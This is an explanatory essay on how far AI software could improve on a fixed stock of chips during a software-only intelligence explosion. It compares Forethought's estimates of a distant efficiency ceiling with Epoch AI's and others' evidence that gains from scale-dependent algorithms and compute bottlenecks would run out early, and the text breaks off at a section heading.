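# How far AI software can improve on fixed hardware, and whether rivals would meet at the limit

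## What an efficiency ceiling is

An efficiency ceiling is the most capability that any software could get out of a given stock of computer hardware. The idea comes up in a debate about what happens if AI systems take over AI research. Chip factories take years to build, but new algorithms don't require new factories, so a company whose AI did its research could, in principle, keep improving its models on the chips it already had. How much it could improve them depends on how far away the ceiling is. Some researchers think gains on existing chips would soon run out, while others think many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) remain.

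### One curve, read two ways

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers. A training program feeds examples to the network and adjusts the numbers to improve its output. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, and researchers measure the amount of computation used in training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. They measure the speed of a running system in FLOP per second.

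Using more FLOP with the same recipe usually gives a better model. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was close to a scaled-up copy of its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working code, while GPT-2 produced mostly incoherent text.

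Nearly everything else that makes AI better counts as software. Eth and Davidson use the word for the structure of the network, the training algorithm, ways of getting good data, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and the "scaffolding" around a finished model that lets it use tools or work in several steps. Anson Ho, who writes on software progress for the research group Epoch AI, suspects that better data accounts for most of the recent gains, and that their usual name, "algorithmic progress", is a bit of a misnomer.

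Ho explains the relation between compute and software with a graph. Training compute runs along the bottom, with each step to the right multiplying it by ten, and capability runs up the side. For a given state of software, capability follows a rising line called the scaling curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP yields a model that scores 50 on some broad test of ability, and that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. If somebody then finds a training method that needs a tenth of the compute to reach any given score, the whole line moves one step to the left.

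There are two ways to use the discovery. A developer can train a model that scores 50 for 10²⁴ FLOP and pocket the difference, which is a downward gain: the same capability for less compute. Or it can spend the full 10²⁵ FLOP as before and get a model that scores 60, which under the old method would have taken 10²⁶. That is an upward gain. In symbols, with C for the physical training compute and E for the efficiency of the software relative to the old method:

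score = 50 + 10 × log₁₀(E × C / 10²⁵)

Training efficiency, E, measures how little compute software needs to reach a given capability. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute that the old software needed to reach the same capability, it has E = 10. Multiplying E by the compute actually used, C, gives the effective compute, which is the amount the old software would have needed to do as well.

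Companies make both downward and upward gains. Eth and Davidson class the step from GPT-3.5 to the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly a downward gain and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as an upward one, and they note that developers get much more excited about upward gains. The tenfold figure in the example is plausible. Ho's best guess is that software improves training efficiency by about ten times a year, though the 80% range runs from two to fifty, and Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

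### Where the two readings come apart

In the formula, a tenfold gain is the same size however the developer uses it, but only because the two lines are parallel and continue forever. Real lines may not be parallel, and they may not continue forever.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is the clearest exception. An early example that Ho cites, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, using 3% of the compute that had gone into training BERT. That is a downward gain of more than thirtyfold, but distillation provides no upward gain at the frontier, where there is no more capable teacher to learn from. A developer that has never used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model cannot use distillation to surpass its own best model.

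The lines can also differ in slope. In experiments that Ho discusses, the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Such an improvement is scale-dependent, meaning that its benefit grows with the size of the training run, so a developer with a small fixed budget benefits less.

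The difference between the two readings matters most near a limit. Suppose that in the invented test the best possible method could score 50 with only 10²⁰ FLOP. The remaining downward gain is then a factor of 100,000. If the line stayed straight, the same method would score 100 with the full 10²⁵ FLOP, five steps higher. But the line might flatten at 70 because the training data contain nothing more to learn. Most of the factor of 100,000 would then reduce the compute needed for a given score but do little to raise the highest score. The old software might also level off at 80 however much compute it got, in which case no amount of effective compute could describe a new method that reaches 90. An estimate of the distance to the ceiling therefore means little unless we know which gain it measures.

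In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of self-improving AI, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that even infinite effective compute would not guarantee a system that beats humans in every area. Much recent progress has come from training models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Performance may level off where no such check exists.

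### Training, running and the software-only loop

Training a model takes a large amount of compute once, while running it, called inference, takes compute every time. Inference efficiency improves when a model of a given capability takes less compute to run, and it can improve separately from training efficiency. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's findings that both improved in image recognition. For a system of constant quality, the compute needed to run it fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, and the compute needed to train it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

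The ceiling is interesting because of the software-only loop, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software yields better AI researchers, and these improve the software again, all on the same chips. Both kinds of efficiency feed this loop. Gains in training efficiency make each AI researcher more able, while gains in inference efficiency let more copies run on the hardware. The number of copies is large from the start. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that a company with enough compute to train a frontier model could afterwards use it to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies.

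Assuming a fixed stock of chips isolates the part of the process that could go fastest, though nobody expects the stock to stay fixed. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill separate the software loop from two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. Training a new model takes about three months. Getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a useful number of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. AI companies can also learn from their own researchers' work, but they don't have the same access to chip engineers' craft knowledge. So the software loop would probably start first and run fastest, which would make its ceiling the first that anyone reached.

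As of late 2026, people still run the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, and that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". People set the priorities and judged the results, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. By November, agents were finishing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help but failing 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). At Anthropic, the model Claude "leads" 26% of research and development work, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

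The effect on the pace of progress is harder to establish. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic closely and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check these findings properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Figures like these also do not measure a software-only loop. OpenAI notes that its available compute has grown significantly since 2025, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra experimenting comes from the agents and how much from the extra chips.

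### Why there must be a ceiling

There is no serious dispute that some ceiling exists. Even Eth and Davidson, who think a runaway software loop is plausible, argue that a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of distinct algorithms, so there is a limit to how intelligent any AI on that hardware could be.

A machine with M bits of memory can start from at most 2ᴹ different contents, including both the program and its data. Each of these can be scored by what the machine then achieves in, say, a year on a fixed set of tasks. The list of scores is finite, so it has a maximum, which is the ceiling for that machine and those tasks. A program that learns or rewrites itself can't exceed this ceiling, because its starting point was already on the list and whatever it becomes must fit in the same memory. If it rents storage elsewhere, the machine has grown and the hardware is no longer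 fixed.

Suppose, for example, that a pocket calculator has one kilobyte of memory, or 8,192 bits. There are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ ways to fill that memory, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe, but none of them makes the calculator an expert physician. A kilobyte holds about a paragraph of English, so a physician's knowledge does not fit, however clever the programming.

But the argument shows very little about where the ceiling is. For a data centre with 10¹⁸ bits of storage, the number of possible contents has about 300 million billion digits. One of those possibilities contains the best program for the machine, but counting them doesn't show whether that program is slightly or vastly better than today's software. The calculator example shows that hardware can be far too small for a job, but not that a modern data centre is too small for any particular job. Eth and Davidson accept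 that progress must slow as software approaches the limit, and add that other limits may lie well below it.

### Which ceiling a fixed stock of chips would meet

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which a self-improving system might level off, and they sit at very different heights.

The highest ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to find things out, could lose a game from a hopeless position, and might make no progress in predicting chaotic systems. The next lower ceiling is the limit of intelligence per unit of resource, which assumes the best possible algorithms on the best possible hardware. Ord points out that our sun is one of some 200 billion stars in the galaxy, so if a mind with the galaxy's resources would outclass a mind with one star's, it will be a very long time before anyone reaches that level. The third is the limit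 of the hardware paradigm, since even an optimal silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.

A software-only loop will generally stop short of all three of these limits. It runs on existing chips, which are worse than the best silicon chips anyone could make, so it will run out of improvements before it reaches the limit of the hardware paradigm, let alone that of the solar system. Single tasks can still reach the limit of intelligence itself. For example, a cheap chip is enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no program can improve on that. But the loop as a whole would not end in omniscience or perfect rationality, though Ord finds that some discussions of the subject tacitly assume it would.

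Strictly defined, the efficiency ceiling is the most capability that any software could get from the available chips. It is the second limit applied to actual hardware. Ord's remaining three kinds of limit all lie at or below this ceiling, and each can constrain progress when the chips stay fixed.

One kind of ceiling is the limit of the algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible program for the same compute, and a research loop that only refined neural networks would stop at the lower level. The hardware doesn't prevent automated researchers from finding a better paradigm, so how firm this limit is depends on whether they would find one.

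Training data impose another limit. The available data lack much of the information about many domains, especially skills that people cannot put into words and things that depend on local context. The result could be a very intelligent system with some skills missing. The data can grow even if the chips are fixed, because AI systems can generate some and gather more, but they can learn about the outside world only as fast as events and experiments there unfold. This mostly limits gains in capability. A developer that wants an existing capability for less compute may already have all the data it needs.

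The last kind of ceiling is an earlier stall, where improvement may stop below every other limit because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Ord also mentions that a system might strain under its own growing size or complexity and stop improving before it was optimal in any sense. This kind of ceiling is the hardest to reason about because it depends on the details of a system that does not yet exist.

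The difference between the ceiling itself and the three lower stops matters for competition. Two developers with identical chips necessarily face the same efficiency ceiling, but they may have different data or work in different paradigms, so one may stall where the other does not. Ord leaves open whether all such climbs would have to end at the same level.

There are three questions to answer. How far above present software is the ceiling, for downward and for upward gains? How fast would a software-only loop approach it, given that each round of improvement takes time? If rival developers all got close to it, would they end up level?

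## The case that the ceiling is many orders of magnitude away

Forethought has published two estimates of the distance to the ceiling, and both are large. The more careful one puts the ceiling between a million and ten quadrillion times above the software that would first automate AI research. Both estimates use the human brain as an intermediate point. The researchers estimate how much less efficiently machines learn than people do, and then how much better than people a machine could learn.

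### Thirteen orders of magnitude beyond GPT-6

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) started from OpenAI's GPT-6, which did not exist when they wrote in February 2025. They guessed its training compute by assuming that compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. OpenAI had used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, or 10,000 times as much. Multiplying by 10,000 again gives roughly 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6.

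They estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. If GPT-6 got as much out of each operation as a brain does, people would learn about 100,000 times more efficiently than it does, a gap of five orders of magnitude. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for how far the best possible learner could improve on a person, a range taken from then-unpublished work by Davidson. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. They call the piece a rough research note and expect gains other than training efficiency to raise the figure somewhat. They also find room for about six orders of magnitude of improvement in chip technology and five in chip production on Earth, so their midpoint for software exceeds the two combined.

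*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a longer paper on the consequences of fast AI progress, relies on the same 100,000-fold gap but makes a much weaker claim about the room above it, putting the best algorithms only at "far beyond 10x" as efficient as a brain. The paper also gives a reason the ceiling matters even if a software-only loop stalls well below it. If we have no idea where the loop will stall and think every doubling on the way up is equally likely, we should expect it to cover about half the distance. Half of 13 orders of magnitude is still a factor of three million.

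### From an automated researcher to the brain

In August 2025 Davidson and a co-author, Houlden, published a fuller version, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They measured from a level of ability instead of a named model. Their starting point is AI that can do all the work of an AI company's researchers, which they define as AI that could replace each researcher with 30 equally capable systems, every one of them thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that a developer trains this automated researcher with 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the biggest company could manage by the end of the decade. The gap to human learning is then

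10²⁸ / 10²⁴ = 10⁴, or four orders of magnitude.

This comparison is only fair if both learners end up equally good, so Davidson and Houlden also assume that the trained AI does as much AI research per operation as a human expert's brain. They chose this assumption partly because it fits their definition. A company that trains on this scale might have 10²¹ FLOP per second for running the trained AI, which is equivalent to a million people at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each brain. If the company had 1,000 researchers, that would be about 1,000 human-equivalents for each of them, close to the 30 × 30 = 900 in the definition. These figures are consistent, but nobody has measured how much AI research a trained AI does per operation compared with a human expert's brain. Davidson and Houlden call this "a very toy calculation" and widen the gap to between two and six orders of magnitude.

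Newer figures for training compute are lower than either paper assumed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* count of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for training GPT-6 Astra, which came out in 2026. That is about a hundredth of the February guess. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On 5 December, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released this year took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. A reply to that post adds that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions.

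Redoing the February subtraction with the actual GPT-6 gives a gap of three instead of five. The total falls to between 7 and 15, with a midpoint of 11.

The August estimate is harder to update, because no company yet has an AI that can do all of its research. GPT-6 Astra was trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP and people still run the research, so with today's software such a system would presumably need more. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate the step from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ takes about 17 months. The assumption of 10²⁸ is therefore still reasonable for a system that arrives in 2028. If better software lets somebody build it with 10²⁷, the gap shrinks from four orders of magnitude to three, because developers will already have used up one order of magnitude of the possible improvement. Both figures are well within the range of two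 to six, so the new data barely change the August total, most of which comes from possible improvement beyond the brain.

### Seven gains beyond the brain

Davidson and Houlden list seven ways a machine could learn more efficiently than a person. Three concern the data and four concern the learner.

| Gain | Claimed factor | Orders of magnitude | Source of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 | Scaling rule for language models |
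| Relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Hours of focused study in a day |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Guess |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 | Guess |
| Human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Rough conversion from IQ points |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Guess |
| Coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Guess |
| All seven multiplied | 7,000 to 90 trillion | 4 to 14 | |

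**More data.** A person takes in very little data for the size of the brain. Davidson and Houlden count about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, against 10¹⁴ synapses, while DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of language models suggests about 20 data points per parameter. If brains followed the same rule, a smaller network trained on more data could match a brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute. Brains may well follow a different rule, so the estimated range for this gain starts at a factor of 10.

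A human expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on focused study. An AI could study for all 24, so it could take in three times as much relevant data. Some of the expert's eight hours went on poetry and history rather than machine learning, so the factor might be as high as ten.

**Better data.** People learn faster from an outstanding teacher who has prepared the material well. AI systems could prepare all of a learner's material to that standard and add demonstrations of work better than any human's. Davidson and Houlden say this would give a gain of at least 3 times and plausibly 300 times.

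**Freedom from biological constraints.** Signals travel slowly through the brain, which limits how evolution could arrange it. A transformer uses the same set of connection strengths in several places at once, which a brain cannot do. A synapse changes according to what happens near it, whereas a training program can adjust every number in a network based on the error in the final output. However, chips have constraints too, such as the time and energy needed to move data to and from memory. Evolution also shaped the brain's hardware and learning method together, while a software improvement loop running on existing chips cannot redesign the hardware to suit the software.

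**Human variation.** People differ a good deal in ability, so combining the best mutations and making more changes of the same kind might raise human intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 points, so 100 points is equivalent to three and a third doublings, or ten times as much computation.

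AI software could use better learning rules than the brain does, because evolution searches blindly and often leaves clumsy designs in place. One nerve in the giraffe, for example, runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. The human genome can hold no more than about 10⁹ bits, which limits how complicated the brain's learning rules can be. AI systems could write far more complicated rules, or put knowledge into a program directly instead of making the program learn it.

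**Coordination.** People have to work together through language, which is slow and imperfect, but copies of an AI could pass each other their internal states. This gain differs from the others in the list because it makes a team more capable without making any member learn more efficiently.

### Why the top came down from 14 to 10

Multiplying the seven lower bounds gives 10 × 3⁶ = 7,290, just under four orders of magnitude. Multiplying the upper bounds gives 9 × 10¹³, just under fourteen. Davidson and Houlden considered the high end "extremely high" and suspected that they had counted some gains twice under different names, so they cut it to 10 orders of magnitude. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between the automated researcher and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16.

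Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they equate this with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. Starting instead from the AI of 2025, they add three orders of magnitude for the software progress still to come before the automated researcher arrives, which gives 9 to 19 years.

The range refers to upward gains, meaning more capability from the same training compute. The top of the range would be absurd for downward gains, meaning the same capability from less compute. Sixteen orders of magnitude below 10²⁸ FLOP is 10¹² FLOP, which on Davidson and Houlden's figures is what a brain does in a thousandth of a second, and nobody could train an AI researcher with that. They accept that the downward limit could be much closer, and say that you could not train human-level AI with the compute GPT-4 uses in a single forward pass.

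The worry about double counting is well founded. A learner with well-chosen and well-explained material would presumably need less of it, so the three gains from data overlap. Differences in people's cleverness must come partly from how their brains learn, so human variation overlaps with better learning rules. But overlap inflates the product of the lower bounds as well as that of the upper bounds, and Davidson and Houlden left the bottom of the range at 4.

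The cut is arbitrary. The first published version put the sum of the upper bounds at 12 orders of magnitude, which the pair reduced to 10. A reader added the bounds up again and got 14. Davidson corrected the sum but left the final figure at 10 for the time being, so the cut grew from two orders of magnitude to four with no new argument for it. The 12 in the February note probably contains the same addition error.

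If we take the seven ranges at face value, treat them as independent and spread the probability in each evenly over its orders of magnitude, the total averages about 9 orders of magnitude, compared with a midpoint of 7 for the published range. About a quarter of the probability lies above 10.

### Which factors have a derivation

Three of the seven factors, more data, relevant data and human variation, have a visible derivation. Together they account for 2 to 7 orders of magnitude. The other four are guesses with no calculation behind them, and they account for another 2 to 7, about half of the claimed distance beyond the brain.

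The derivations are not equally good. The relevant-data derivation is simple arithmetic about the length of a day, though an AI that skipped poetry and history would lose some breadth as it became more efficient at AI research. The human-variation derivation depends on extrapolating the IQ scale far beyond the people it was designed to rank.

Nearly everything else depends on the factor for more data. Davidson and Houlden report that Tamay Besiroglu wrote code to calculate it from the Chinchilla results and found 4.5 orders of magnitude. That figure is a downward gain, but Davidson and Houlden include it in a total of upward gains. The Chinchilla scaling rule also can't apply to brains unchanged, because it would imply that a language model could match a brain after training with 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a sixtieth of what the barely coherent GPT-2 took. The 4.5 figure is valid only if brains follow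 a rule of the same shape but are far more efficient throughout. This is possible, but Davidson and Houlden offer no evidence for it. Without this factor, the gains that have a derivation total only one or two orders of magnitude.

Critics challenged the guesses as soon as the paper appeared. One asked why better learning rules should yield a gain of 3 to 30 times and not 300 or 3 million, given that the known laws of physics hardly constrain the answer, and why the gain from better data should stop at 300. The same critic complained that the equations and simulations would lead readers to overestimate how much evidence there was.

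Davidson conceded much of this. The estimates came from interviewing people with relevant knowledge about ways learning could improve beyond the brain, asking them to guess the size of each gain, and having others review the results. The paper included an entry for better learning rules because a reviewer had said that there could be further fundamental improvements, and leaving them out would have biased the total downwards. Davidson said this entry in effect covered all other possible improvements and was especially ungrounded. Davidson also agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the paper, and that a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

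Davidson did not accept that the exercise was empty. The interviews could have turned up no large gains beyond the brain, but they turned up several, which widened Davidson's own view of how far the process could go. That is a fair defence of the claim that the ceiling lies above the brain, but it gives much less support to any particular number. Davidson admitted that nothing in the paper rules out one of the factors being enormous, and nothing in it rules out one being close to 1 either. Six of the seven ranges start at 3, and multiplying those six lower bounds gives 729, which accounts for nearly three of the four orders of magnitude at the bottom of the overall range.

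### What the historical record can show

Davidson and Houlden themselves raise the objection that nobody has ever seen software gains on this scale. The largest they could find in Epoch AI's work was a hundredfold drop, over three years, in the compute needed to match GPT-2.

But as a reader pointed out, this is a downward gain, and there is less room for those than for upward gains. The compute needed to match a model as weak as GPT-2 may soon approach a minimum, even if much larger upward gains remain. Davidson had not appreciated this and agreed that it weakened the case against a high upper bound. To measure an upward gain, researchers would have to train the best model they could today with the compute used for GPT-3, then work out how much compute the methods of GPT-3's time would have needed to match it. Davidson knew of no such data.

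Recent progress could also overstate what is possible on fixed hardware, because some of it came from scale-dependent improvements that paid off only as training runs grew. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this makes a runaway loop less likely but thinks the effect is small. Davidson's reason is that AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. This is a guess about companies' private practices, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

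The same reader noted that very large total gains have some precedent, since the cost of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas the seven gains start from the brain. As a closer comparison, Davidson estimated that computers could exceed the brain's energy efficiency by about six orders of magnitude before reaching a physical limit. That is within the range of 4 to 10, but it concerns energy and not learning, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

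Davidson then tested how much the disputed upper bound matters by raising it from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the brain. This restored the full 14 and added 2 in case some of the ranges were too low. In the simulation he and Houlden built on these numbers, the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year hardly changed, because three years of progress needs only about three orders of magnitude, which is below even the lowest ceiling they consider. The chance of fitting in more than ten years' progress rose by about ten percentage points, from around 15%. The chance of more than fifteen years' progress in under four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. Davidson thought 16 was too high but that someone else could reasonably use it.

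## The case that gains on fixed hardware run out early

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI systems improving their own software without more chips could easily stall after less than one order of magnitude of improvement. Ho also expects strong bottlenecks, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at only about 15%.

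Research needs experiments as well as ideas, so Erdil and Barnett argued that a company with many more automated researchers but no more chips would run short of compute for experiments. They knew of no good estimate of how far extra thinking can replace missing experiments in AI research, so they borrowed an estimate of how easily capital replaces labour in American manufacturing. If AI research is similar, the shortage would limit progress within the first factor of ten. They conceded that the evidence is weak and that AI research may be unusual. They also pointed out that automating much programming work had not dramatically sped up science. That was fair in 2025, but it carries less weight now that METR has judged that AI is probably speeding up progress at Anthropic.

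Erdil and Barnett claim that research on a fixed stock of chips would stall long before anyone found the best possible software. That could be true even if the best possible software were ten orders of magnitude better than today's, so their argument doesn't imply that the limit is close.

Ho's main worry is that much of the past decade's software progress may have happened only because training runs kept using more compute. If so, we can learn little from its speed about what would happen on fixed chips.

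### How fast software has improved

Ho collects the published estimates of how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. The estimates come from Ho and colleagues in 2024 and 2025, from Scher, and from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |
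| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, alternative regression | 20 times | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the lowest of these with two similar figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year, and another team estimated about threefold from the prices of open models. Ho's guess of tenfold is higher partly because it includes post-training, which the published estimates mostly miss.

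The ranges are wide because companies seldom publish their training compute, so researchers have only a handful of models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, or 244 million-fold in a year. The statistical methods avoid such absurd results by making assumptions, which can also be wrong. One of Ho's papers assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date. Whitfill argued that this could bias the result badly, and Ho says the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

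It is easier to pick one old model and measure what it takes to match it today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) does this with GPT-2's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach that loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), found that the cost of matching GPT-2 fell by a similar factor, from about $43,000 to about $73. His figure includes cheaper hardware and uses a benchmark score instead of the loss, so it is only a rough check. Both results are downward gains at a level of ability that developers passed years ago.

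Many of the improvements behind Karpathy's figure began in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR's *expenditure horizon* (2026) estimates that each additional 1% of speed in this contest now costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human contributors kept finding more. The agents' result comes from a single run in mid-2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

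### Gains that came from larger training runs

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. But both are transformers, and Ho finds it hard to see how the differences between them could add up to that much.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains by experiment. They first took a very small transformer, with 3.6 million adjustable numbers, replaced its modern parts with older ones one at a time, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency by 44%, and changing where and how the network rescales its internal signals improved it by 87%. The learning-rate schedules they tried differed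 in efficiency by less than 5%.

Four changes together improved efficiency only 1.33-fold, not the 3.43-fold expected from multiplying their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would probably run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much of a century's progress came from engines. The same problem could affect Davidson and Houlden's estimate in the previous section, which they made by multiplying seven separately guessed gains.

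Next they compared the transformer with the LSTM, the type of network language researchers commonly used before 2017. They trained both at a range of sizes on the same web text. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest transformer runs about 10¹⁸, tiny amounts by current standards. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, the two figures given in the first section.

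The advantage grows because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. With C for training compute, the fitted curves in the revised version of the paper are

transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

The 1.9 stands for the part of the text that no model could predict. If we set the two losses equal, the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer is proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4.

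Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, their figure for the largest training runs of 2025. That is nearly seven million times the compute at which they measured the 26-fold advantage, so the advantage should grow by a factor of about 440, to roughly 11,500. They then added a factor of two, from other people's work, for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. That gives about 23,000, close to the 21,400 they published for the whole period from 2017 to 2025.

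Gundlach and colleagues attribute an 846-fold efficiency gain to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, and a gain of nearly 10-fold to a correction in how developers divide compute between network size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised putting most additional compute into larger networks. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that network size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at around 10²⁰ FLOP, but the older one wastes more and more compute beyond that. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and 9.4 at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

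Both changes are scale-dependent, and together they account for 91% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Everything else in the calculation improved efficiency by a factor of about 2.5 over eight years.

### What happens when compute stops growing

A scale-dependent improvement continues to look like progress for years after its discovery. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer that trains the same type of mixture-of-experts transformer every year and increases only the compute. The developer's efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it does not rise when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the mixture-of-experts design stays twice as efficient as that baseline. If the compute stopped growing, the 63% annual gain would also fall to zero.

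Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme formula for this. With A for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute,

capability = min(A, T) × T.

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Capability remains at T², or 10,000, until somebody adds chips.

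Real algorithms are less extreme, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Tillman, gives a more realistic estimate of the loss. If training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2017 to 2025, the total efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues found would shrink from 21,400-fold to 155-fold. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, which a developer can adopt only once. The factor of two for mixture-of-experts may also depend on scale. One paper that Tillman cites found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and in both papers the gain grew with compute.

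This is the best evidence for an early stall, but it rests on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs ended more than six orders of magnitude below the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues draw their conclusions, and Ho calls even five orders "heroic" extrapolation. The total is sensitive to that extrapolation. In the revised version of the paper, the total for 2012 to 2023 fell from 6,930 to 3,360, although the measured advantages changed only a little, to 7.9 and 29. When the team varied the gap between the two exponents by a quarter up or down, keeping the curve fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale and that better settings might narrow the gap.

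The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the measured gain in all of these variations. But if the true gap is smaller, the calculation explains less of the historical progress, and more of it must have come from something else. Ho thinks some of it did, because models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data could explain that improvement, but scale dependence cannot.

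### How much came from better data

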